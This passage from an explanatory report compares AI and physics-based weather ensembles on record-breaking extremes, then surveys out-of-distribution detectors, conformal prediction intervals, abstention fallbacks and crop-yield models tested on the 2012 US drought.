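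Their main measure for records was the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a record is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 40% scores 0.18. A model therefore can't improve its score by exaggerating. The score covers every day, not just the days with records, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

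At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record-breaking events was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The AI ensembles did better at every lead time and in every region, though WeatherGen was only 1% to 2% better in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. WeatherNext 2 was more than 30% better in Asia.

The Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for the correct forecast. But a grower who should protect a crop whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.5% would protect it if given the correct forecast and leave it unprotected if given the forecast of zero.

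Wessel and colleagues therefore also examined tail calibration, which requires that records occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply and that their sizes match the forecast sizes. For every 100 records that the physics-based ensemble's 72-hour forecasts implied, 148 occurred. The figure was about 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 94 to 96 for WeatherGen. Both AI ensembles also forecast the sizes of records reliably. If the physics-based ensemble were off by the same factor at every probability, the actual chance of a record would be about 6% when it forecast 4%, so a user who takes precautions at 5% would wrongly leave a crop or road unprotected.

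The study also counted how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble. Depending on the lead time, this happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physics-based ensemble and 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2. The ensemble may still have given a warning in some cases, because a member can exceed the old record without reaching the new one. The count includes only days when a record occurred, so it favours forecasts that run hot.

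Wessel and colleagues showed this effect with a simple statistical correction, which adjusted the average and spread of the physics-based ensemble at each location. They fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. In 2022, records exceeded every member of the corrected ensemble only 9% to 16% of the time, about as often as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble now forecast too many records, and only 72 occurred for every 100 it implied. Its Brier score was 14% better than the raw ensemble's, which is more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness on heat records was therefore correctable, though this correction did not remove all of it.

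*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast wind speed considerably better than its AI model, AIFS, before statistical correction, but only slightly better after it.

During the July 2022 heatwave in Europe, London passed its 1979–2017 temperature record on 19 July. About four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first but their later forecasts corrected this, while the physics-based ensemble was too cool throughout.

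Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulty with records because they learn from the same historical data. In the 2022 results, any such difficulty did not make the AI ensembles' heat forecasts worse than the physics-based ensemble's. But the AI ensembles may have learned from similar heat elsewhere, so the test provides little evidence about how they would forecast events that have never occurred anywhere in the world.

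In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) added noise in four ways to create 50 slightly different starting states for three older AI models, including GraphCast and FuXi. The resulting ensembles came closer to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and to an AI ensemble trained to give probabilities, but didn't match them. The choice of model affected the results more than the noise method. The models did better on extreme temperatures than on extreme rain.

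### What counts as the truth

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so these tests compare forecasts with reconstructions of the weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES analyses, which are ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. These analyses have a grid spacing of about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5, and show more detail around mountains and coasts.

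The two reconstructions often disagree about where and when records occurred. For 2022, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records and the HRES analyses have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Many of the others fall on similar days and in nearby cells. The number of wind records differed even more in the 2020 test, with 53,345 in ERA5 and 338,235 in the HRES analyses.

The ranking of the models can depend on which reconstruction they are scored against. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the two AI ensembles at 72 hours, when it was night over most land, but a worse one at 84 hours, when it was mostly day. Wessel and colleagues trace most of the AI ensembles' losses to records that appear only in the HRES analyses. The AI ensembles gave these records a high probability, which counted as a success when scored against the HRES analyses but as a false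 alarm when scored against ERA5.

An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when tested against ERA5 but did worst of all the models when tested against the HRES analyses. AI models seem to pick up the quirks of their training data, so testing them against that same data gives them an advantage. The physics-based model can have the same advantage against the HRES analyses, since ECMWF uses that model to produce them.

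Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both reconstructions use their readings. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, while WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This supports the main result, but the advantage at 72 hours is less than half as large as it was against the HRES analyses. About half of the stations' record-breaking readings were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. As with Dubai's rain, a forecast averaged over an area can miss a local extreme.

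The test is also limited to temperature in 2022. Temperature varies smoothly enough to provide large samples, unlike cyclones or extreme rain. ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid, so the ensemble may now perform better than it did in the test. The older test covered two years and three kinds of record, but it included only models that give a single forecast.

### The 2021 heatwave and other individual records

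Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared forecasts of extreme weather from AI models or AI-physics hybrids with those from physics-based models. They concluded that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to do better on intensity and record-breaking events. But only a handful of the papers examined record-breaking events explicitly, and almost all of that evidence concerns models that give a single forecast. The review excluded preprints, so it does not include the 2022 ensemble test.

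Pasche and colleagues (2025) examined the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but less accurate over the whole area and period. At short lead times, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models during the heatwave but not in ordinary summers, which Pasche and colleagues took as a sign that the AI models extrapolate poorly. However, HRES was worse at forecasting the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

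The same paper found that the two AI models beat HRES at several lead times on the North American winter storm of February 2021, which caused the Texas blackouts. Texas had had comparable cold before, so the contrast fits the idea that AI models do better on extremes with precedents. But the contrast rests on only two events, and another study in the review found that a different AI model, Aurora, did worse than an American physics-based model on the Texas freeze as the lead time approached seven days.

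AI models often forecast a record event in the right place at the right time but make it too weak. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, physics-based models moved the front too slowly. AI models timed it better but smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. Schumacher and colleagues (2025) suggest that the AI models had learned the typical speed of such fronts. If so, they could be badly wrong about a front that moved at an unusual speed.

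Similarly, a few days before the record rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location and timing of the rain better than HRES did. But it underestimated the total, even when its forecast started as the rain began. A city could have used GraphCast to decide where to send pumps, but would have sent too few if it had used the forecast total to decide how many.

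### Which forecast is worth more

Which model is better can also depend on the cost of protection. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison by Olivetti and colleagues (2026) that applied the cost-loss rule to AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES correctly forecast more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss. AIFS gave fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection was expensive. The results also varied by location and type of weather.

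Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 days will be extreme. One model correctly forecasts 16 of them and raises 40 false alarms, and another forecasts 12 and raises 10. If a day of protection costs C and an unprotected extreme day costs L, a planner pays 56C + 4L using the first model and 22C + 8L using the second. The first model is cheaper when C/L is below 4/34, or about 0.12. An orchard grower with a ratio of 0.02 to 0.05 would do better with the first model, while a road authority with a ratio of 0.125 for gritting would do slightly better with the second.

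An ensemble can serve both users because each can choose a different probability at which to act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested this on the warmest tenth of days at each location. One day ahead, a single AI forecast was useful only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the AI ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.71. The single forecast would therefore not have helped the orchard grower, whose ratio is below 0.06. These days were moderately warm, not record-breaking, but a wide range of probabilities is at least as necessary for rarer events.

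### Combining AI and physics

Planners can also use hybrid systems, which combine AI with a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues found that these systems gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements in their review. Most of them use AI to correct the physics-based model's output. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, for example, this kind of correction reduced HRES's errors by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed over mountainous terrain.

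Other hybrids use the AI model for large weather patterns and the physics-based model for local detail. In one method, called spectral nudging, researchers run a physics-based model and regularly adjust its large-scale patterns towards an AI forecast. Smaller features still develop according to the physical equations. Canadian researchers used this method with GraphCast to improve their national model while keeping its fine detail.

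A regional physics-based model can also take the weather at the edges of its region from an AI forecast. For the North China floods of July 2023, Xu and colleagues (2024) took it from Pangu-Weather instead of an American physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of where 400 mm of rain would fall from three days ahead to 8.5.

These results make sense because AI models tend to predict the position of large weather systems well, while physics-based models tend to predict their intensity well. But most of the studies compared a hybrid with an uncorrected physics-based forecast, and many did not test record-breaking events. A correction learned from past errors can also fail for events outside the historical record. For example, the corrected ECMWF ensemble predicted too many heat records. Hybrids need a working physics-based model, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather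 to climate* warns that purely AI-based forecasts would suffer too if physics-based modelling deteriorated.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers tested the same forecasts in the same way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using the same 708 starting times in 2022, the same grid and the same HRES analyses for all four models. One of its scores, the potential CRPS, first converts each single forecast into probabilities, so a forecast is not penalized merely for being muted.

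A fair comparison on recent records would still leave open whether AI models can forecast events unlike any in their training data. To test this, Shruti Nath of the University of Oxford and her co-authors have proposed that developers leave an agreed set of "iconic" extremes, such as the Pacific Northwest heatwave, out of the training data and use them only for testing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*. Randomly chosen test data would not reliably test this ability, because the training and test sets can then contain equally extreme events, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* points out.

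The organisers of such a test would have to decide how much data to leave out of training. If developers removed only the 2021 heatwave, a model could still learn from similar heatwaves elsewhere, as AI models apparently did with Dubai's rain. Removing every comparable heatwave would test extrapolation, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed strong cyclones from every ocean. Both tests would be useful, but a model could pass the first and fail the second. Developers would need to train a separate copy for testing, because weather services would want their working models to learn from every extreme on record.

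Shared benchmarks would make it harder to choose convenient cases. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) provide a common set of heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm days, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain) from 2020 to 2024. They ask developers to keep all five years out of training, although some recent models have already been trained on the full ERA5 archive. The benchmark uses direct observations where possible and includes less severe heat, cold and storm days, so that a model that always forecasts an extreme loses points for false alarms. The heatwave scores cover nighttime temperatures because people are more likely to die when nights stay too warm for them to cool down.

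*TailWeather* (2026) provides a global dataset of values that are rare for the local climate, and reports that models with small average temperature errors can still be poor at detecting heatwaves. Developers can also train models on this dataset, but they would then need to test them on other extremes.

Extreme Weather Bench includes events because of their impact, and not all of them broke records. So far it scores only single forecasts, which leaves out the ensembles that did best on record heat in 2022. McGovern and colleagues plan to add scores for forecast probabilities.

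## Can a system tell when it has left the range of its data?

A bad forecast does less harm if the planner knows not to rely on it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each new case by how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. But the planner mainly wants to know whether the prediction will be wrong, which the score doesn't directly measure. The detector can flag a season that is unusual in ways that don't affect the harvest, or miss one with ordinary weather where the model's harvest forecast is badly wrong.

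### Distance to the training data

The simplest detectors measure how far a new case is from past ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this in standard deviations and allows for inputs that move together. If x is the new case, and the past data have average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose hot summers on a farm are usually dry, with a correlation of −0.8 between temperature and rainfall. A summer that is two standard deviations hotter and two standard deviations drier than average has a distance of 2.1. An equally hot summer that is two standard deviations wetter than average has a distance of 6.3, because hot, wet summers are rare there. A check that compares each input only with its own past range could pass both summers.

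The Mahalanobis distance suits data that form a single cloud. If a region has had only very wet and very dry years, a year halfway between them is close to the average and gets a low score, although no such year has occurred. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the most similar past cases.

Environmental scientists use a nearest-neighbour method to decide which parts of a map they can rely on. Meyer and Pebesma introduced it in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020). They weight each input by its importance to the model, find the distance from a location to the nearest training point, and divide by the average distance between training points to get a dissimilarity index. Locations with an index below a threshold form the "area of applicability", where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software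 package for checking such maps, sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.7. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance, since a prediction based on one similar location is less reliable than one based on fifty.

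According to *waywiser*, prediction errors often grow as the index rises. But the index's importance weights come from the same record as the model. If a region has never had a serious drought, soil moisture may have little importance in the model, and the index would then barely rise for the driest soil ever measured there.

Detectors for neural networks have a similar weakness, because they usually measure distance between the network's internal features rather than between the raw inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Training had not required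 the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

### Density models and disagreement

A density model estimates how probable each combination of inputs is, so the system can flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues show that even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. In their example, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. These could be summer temperatures relative to normal. Very cold and very hot summers are both improbable under the ordinary curve, so a detector based on the true density flags cold summers as readily as hot ones. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking summers by temperature alone gives 0.92, but choosing that ranking requires knowing in advance that the abnormal summers will be hot.

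Another approach is to train several models on the same data and treat disagreement among their predictions as a warning. This fails if the models all extrapolate in the same way. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this failure, which it calls "consensus without competence", in an ensemble of ReLU networks. The networks all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so their predictions barely differed even though the errors were large.

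Disagreement between models still gives some indication of which predictions are less reliable. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of putting an interval around a prediction on seven engineering datasets. In the hardest tests, an ensemble of five networks tended to give wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. But the intervals, which should have contained 95% of outcomes, contained only 60%. A planner could use such an ensemble to decide which predictions to check first, but not to judge how wrong they might be.

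Collecting more data of the usual kind doesn't fix this. Li and colleagues point out that models' predictions get closer together as their training data grow, even if none of the new data resemble the abnormal cases. Training on a thousand more mild summers could therefore bring an ensemble's predictions for the first extreme summer closer together without making them any more accurate.

### How detectors perform in tests

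In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, CALD, with 15 others on 14 datasets, including medical records, loans and images. The underlying models, TabPFN and TabICL, make predictions from a table of examples without being retrained for each task. The researchers set every detector to raise a false alarm on about 5% of batches from the original data, then gave it batches of 128 cases from shifted data. In seven datasets the shift was harmful, meaning it cut the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. In the other seven, accuracy fell by less or rose.

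CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of known cases. If the model can easily do both, the batch is probably unfamiliar. The table averages the published results over each group of seven datasets.

| Detector | Alarm when the shift was harmful | No alarm when it was harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
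| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The nearest-neighbour detector raised the alarm on 86% of batches whether or not the shift did any harm. It detected changes in the data well but could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. CALD with TabICL did better, though it raised a false alarm on 43% of harmless batches. Nguyen and colleagues chose some of CALD's settings using known shifted data, which a planner would not have, but they report that fixed settings gave similar average detection.

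Tests for a shift in the data suit a lender with hundreds of applications a week better than a grower, who sees one season a year. A shift is much easier to detect in 128 cases than in one. Data from many fields doesn't make up for this, because the fields all have the same weather.

A planner also can't just adopt the detector that did best in a published comparison, because performance depends on the data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the Mahalanobis distance works well on compact datasets but gets worse on broad ones. In *SABRE* (2026), detectors based on the model's confidence worked on everyday photographs. On images of human tissue they did worse than chance, scoring normal tissue as more unusual than true outliers, while the Mahalanobis distance still worked.

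*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test closer to a planner's problem. Detectors had to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches, and flag unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's new method reached 0.80. A farm's planning system similarly needs to accept an unusual but harmless spring and still flag a harmful one that looks normal.

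### Limits in theory

Better detectors would not remove all of the difficulty, because a developer normally has only ordinary data and doesn't know what the abnormal cases will look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a condition that a detection problem must meet for any method to learn to solve it, and proves from this condition that learning is impossible in several settings.

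Overlap helps explain why. Suppose a cool, wet May sometimes comes before an abnormal season and sometimes before an ordinary one. Whether to raise the alarm in such a May depends on how common abnormal seasons are and how often they begin that way, and a record of ordinary seasons contains neither figure.

Fang and colleagues say that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, where the amount of data required can depend on the problem instead of being one amount that is enough for every problem. So detection may often be possible, but a planner with 40 seasons of data can't tell whether 40 is enough.

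### Familiar inputs, changed outcomes

Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, is the most dangerous case for a detector because the inputs can look normal. When denser sowing made maize in the American Midwest more sensitive to dry air, a detector that monitored only the weather would have missed the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states the general rule that nobody can detect concept shift from new data without outcomes.

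Nguyen and colleagues showed this by swapping the outcome labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs unchanged. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth it rose to 0.79, but only because the researchers' sampling had also slightly changed the inputs.

A simple range check can miss changes that make a model unreliable. Lawal and colleagues used data from an air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. They trained models on data up to the end of November 2004 to estimate carbon monoxide levels from the sensor's signals, then tested them on data from December onwards. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the earlier range, so a range check would have passed nearly all of them. But winter weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship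 between the signals and carbon monoxide levels. Intervals designed to contain 95% of the true values contained between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. Coverage stayed low all winter, and the good results from the preceding months had not indicated that it would fall.

Planners can catch some of these changes by measuring more variables, but only if someone has guessed what might change. If the maize model had included sowing density as an input, the shift towards denser fields would have shown up as unfamiliar inputs.

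A planner can look for signs that a system has left the range of its data by comparing its predictions with outcomes as they arrive. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes monitors that compare a recent window of cases with a reference set to detect harmful changes in the model's error. These monitors can detect such changes whatever the cause, but only after the outcomes are known. A power company learns within hours whether its demand forecast was right, while a grower can check a yield forecast only once a year. If a yield model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare, and the model starts to overestimate by 1 tonne, then after four harvests the average error has a standard error of 0.5 tonnes. A test that raises the alarm at two standard errors would have only about an even chance of detecting the change by then.

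### Why most alarms can be false

When abnormal seasons are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector seems accurate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of abnormal seasons and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and one season in 50 is abnormal. In 1,000 seasons, it would catch 19 of the 20 abnormal ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 normal ones, so only 19 of its 68 alarms (28%) would be correct. If one season in 200 were abnormal, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

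An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. The chance of an abnormal season is 2% before the system is checked, 28% if the alarm sounds, and about 0.1% if it doesn't. Under the cost-loss rule, a grower should respond to the alarm with any protection that costs less than 28% of the loss it would prevent. Most of the cost-loss ratios in Richardson's collection are far below 28%.

The 95% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate are also hard to verify. Two false alarms in 40 normal seasons give an estimated rate of 5%, but are consistent with true rates from about 0.6% to 17%. At 17%, only one alarm in ten would be right. The catch rate is even harder to verify. If the record contains no abnormal seasons, the planner can measure it only by testing the detector on simulated extremes or on extremes from elsewhere.

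Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 88% of the joint alarms would be correct. Independence is unlikely, though, because an odd but harmless season can trigger both. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar approach, adding a check for a drop in the model's confidence. In a version of CALD with fixed settings, the share of harmless batches that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. On bank marketing data, however, the model's confidence collapsed even though the shift was harmless, so the second check removed none of the false alarms.

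### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to label a case as normal or abnormal. It uses the sizes of past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. In the basic version, the planner takes n past cases that the model did not train on, works out how far off each prediction was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the planner picks the error at position

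k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and adds it to and subtracts it from the new prediction.

The method works with any model, however poor, and assumes only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. The same argument gave the odds of a new temperature record.

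With 40 past seasons and a 95% target, 41 × 0.95 is 38.95, which rounds up to 39, so the planner uses the 39th smallest error. For a 99% target, 41 × 0.99 is 40.59, so the planner would need the 41st smallest error, but it has only 40. The only interval that guarantees 99% coverage is then infinitely wide. The largest of the 40 errors supports a target of at most 40/41, or 97.6%. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 past seasons.

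*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses extreme value theory to estimate how likely forecast errors larger than any on record are, and applies the method to flood forecasts. The resulting prediction intervals are finite even at very high confidence levels, but they rely on assumptions about the tail of the error distribution that ordinary conformal prediction does not need.

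The guarantee is also an average over all seasons, so a 95% interval could miss the harvest in every abnormal season and still meet its target. If one season in 50 is abnormal and the interval contains the harvest in all the others, it would miss only 2% of the time.

The theory holds up well when cases are exchangeable. Lawal and colleagues report that the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset when the test cases came from the same conditions as the training cases. In harder tests, which included power output in hotter weather and ships at higher speeds, average coverage fell to 48%, 56% and 75% for the three conformal methods that always give a finite interval.

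In a test on the heating of buildings, models trained on designs with a glazing ratio of up to 25% had to predict the heating load at 40%. Two methods based on decision trees predicted the same average load at 40% as at 25%, 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, but the true average at 40% was 25.4. The conformal step widened one of these methods' prediction intervals by an amount that had been enough for buildings like those in the training data, but at 40% glazing the intervals contained the true value only 4% of the time.

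The reliability of a prediction interval also depends on how a planner counts past cases. In Lawal and colleagues' predictions of how long jet engines would last, one method's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% when they drew the past errors at random from all the engines' records instead of setting whole engines aside. The errors were too small because the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines. Similarly, fields in the same season share much of their weather, so for a planner worried about the weather, a thousand fields over 40 seasons are closer to 40 cases than to 40,000. That is too few for a 99% interval, which needs 99 seasons.

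The intervals can still hold under moderate changes in conditions. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to a system that identifies and sprays weeds, and reports that the system kept its target coverage of weeds on new farms without retraining. But different farms are not strictly exchangeable, so this result doesn't guarantee the same coverage on another farm.

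### Weighting past cases

If planners know that hot summers are becoming more common, they can give more weight to errors from past hot summers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed that this restores the guarantee if each past case gets a weight proportional to

w(x) = future frequency of inputs x / past frequency of inputs x

If a record has 36 mild summers and 4 hot ones, but half of all future summers will be hot, the method gives each mild summer a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each hot one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights in each group then total 20. The method also gives a weight to the summer being predicted and treats its unknown error as infinite. If that summer is mild, it makes up 1.4% of the total weight, and a 95% interval is finite. If it is hot, it makes up 5/45, or 11%, so the known errors account for only 89% of the weight and a 95% interval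 is infinite.

If the record has no hot summers, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. *JAWS* (2022) formally requires that every kind of input that can occur in future had some chance of occurring in the past. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the planner must know the ratio of frequencies, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same. Weighting therefore helps when the mix of summers changes, but not when a summer is hotter than any before or a crop has become more sensitive to heat.

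A system that gives an infinite interval is abstaining, or declining to predict. In the hard tests, Lawal and colleagues' weighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Where conditions had changed only moderately, the researchers could calculate the exact weights for six of the datasets. Using these instead of estimates made no useful difference, as the method abstained on 28% of cases compared with 26%. It abstained because it had too few relevant past cases, which better weights can't provide.

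It also sometimes gave finite intervals when it shouldn't have. When predicting the strength of old concrete from data on younger concrete, it did so for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

### Adapting to recent misses

Gibbs and Candès took a different route in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They let the system widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the rate the system uses for forecast t, the update is

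αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ means a wider interval.

The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about how the future relates to the past. After T forecasts,

|actual miss rate − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

With a target and starting value of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the right-hand side after 20 seasons is (0.95 + 0.05)/(0.05 × 20) = 1, so the guarantee allows any miss rate from 0 to 100%. Lowering the limit to five percentage points takes 400 forecasts, which is about 17 days of hourly forecasts for a power grid or 400 years of forecasts for an annual harvest.

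If the planner keeps using the same 40 past errors, the updates would also leave the grower with no usable interval for nine seasons after a single bad one. One miss lowers αₜ from 5% to 0.25%, and each success raises it by only 0.25 percentage points. With so few errors, the intervals are infinite until αₜ is back above 1/41, or about 2.4%.

A larger step tightens the guarantee without making the forecasts more useful. At γ = 0.5, the limit after 20 seasons drops to 14.5 percentage points, but one miss leads to 18 seasons of infinite intervals, which can't miss. *conformalForecast* (2026) lists later versions of the method, including one that combines the results of several competing procedures. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the basic guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data.

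Adaptive intervals can respond to concept shift because they use outcomes as well as inputs. They suit a lasting change, such as an ageing sensor, much better than a single record-breaking season, because they widen only after that season is over.

### After the alarm

In theory, abstaining is a sound response when a system leaves the range of its data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that any guarantee against arbitrary shifts in the data must either assume something about the shift or let the system sometimes decline to act. In the paper, a system that abstains hands the decision to an expert.

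Systems often fail to abstain when they should. Most methods make a system abstain when its confidence is low, but according to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), few researchers have tested this on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested it on a simple artificial dataset, corrupted photographs and cancer images from a new hospital. As the shift grew, the systems became worse at choosing the easy cases to answer. The paper calls such systems "over-confidently wrong" and recommends adding a separate safeguard against shifts.

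A planner who abstains from predicting still has to act, so an alarm is only as useful as the fallback, the simpler or safer action that replaces the model's choice. For the grower choosing between maize and sorghum, maize earns 500 more per hectare in a normal year, and sorghum earns 800 more in a drought. Suppose the detector from the base-rate example raises its alarm before sowing, and the abnormal seasons are droughts. Over 1,000 seasons, switching to sorghum after each alarm would lose 500 per hectare in each of the 49 false alarms, or 24,500, and gain 800 in each of the 19 droughts the detector catches, or 15,200. The grower would earn more on average by ignoring the alarm, because sorghum is the better choice on average only when the chance of drought is above 38%, and the alarm raises it to only 28%.

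If the droughts were bad enough to cost 2,000 per hectare with maize and 400 with sorghum, the gain would be 30,400 and switching would pay. Switching might also be right in the milder case if a single drought loss on maize would bankrupt the farm, because it cuts the number of such losses from 20 to 1. In either case, a cheaper fallback, such as reserving extra water for irrigation, could be worth using after every alarm.

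Some fallbacks do harm, as when ECMWF's quality check discarded correct readings from storm Martin.

Human review is a common suggestion, but there is less evidence for it than for the alarms. Nguyen and colleagues tested when detectors raise alarms, and Lawal and colleagues tested when a method abstains, but neither study measured whether a person or a fallback rule then made a better decision. A reviewer who finds that 49 of 68 alarms were false may well start dismissing them. The event may also be as far outside the reviewer's experience as it is outside the model's data, as it was for ERCOT's meteorologist in 2021. Review seems most likely to help when the reviewer can consult something the model didn't use, such as a physics-based forecast or records from a place that has already had such an event.

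## How well crop-yield models predict harvests in unprecedented seasons

Researchers can test a yield model on a past disastrous season by training it only on earlier years and comparing its predictions with what farms produced. The predictions can be wrong because the weather differed from the forecast, because the crop responded to the weather in a way that earlier seasons didn't reveal, or because the harvest depended on something missing from the inputs, such as a disease. A planner needs to know which of these caused the error, because a better weather forecast won't correct a model that wrongly estimates how maize responds to dry air.

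### The 2012 drought in the US Corn Belt

In 2012 one of the worst droughts in 50 years struck the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the United States. Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2025), in *VITA*, give the average maize yield across 763 counties there as 108 bushels per acre, 27% below the average of the previous five years. (One bushel per acre is about 63 kg per hectare.)

Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, trained nine models on data from before 2012 and used them to predict each county's yield in 2012. The inputs were 16 daily weather measures from April to early November and yields from earlier years. The season's most unusual features were its vapour pressure deficit, which measures how much more moisture the air could hold, and the amount of water that such air draws from soil and plants.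 Total rainfall was less unusual.

The table shows some of the results, with errors given as root mean square errors in bushels per acre. Lasso is a linear regression that drops weak inputs. VITA is a neural network trained first on weather data and then on yields. R² is the share of the variation between counties that a model accounts for. A model that predicted the year's true average for every county would score zero.

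| Model | R², 2012 | Error, 2012 | R², 2013 | Error, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 37.9 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 36.1 | – | – |
| Lasso | 0.41 | 31.4 | 0.40 | 23.9 |
| VITA | 0.56 | 27.1 | 0.58 | 20.0 |
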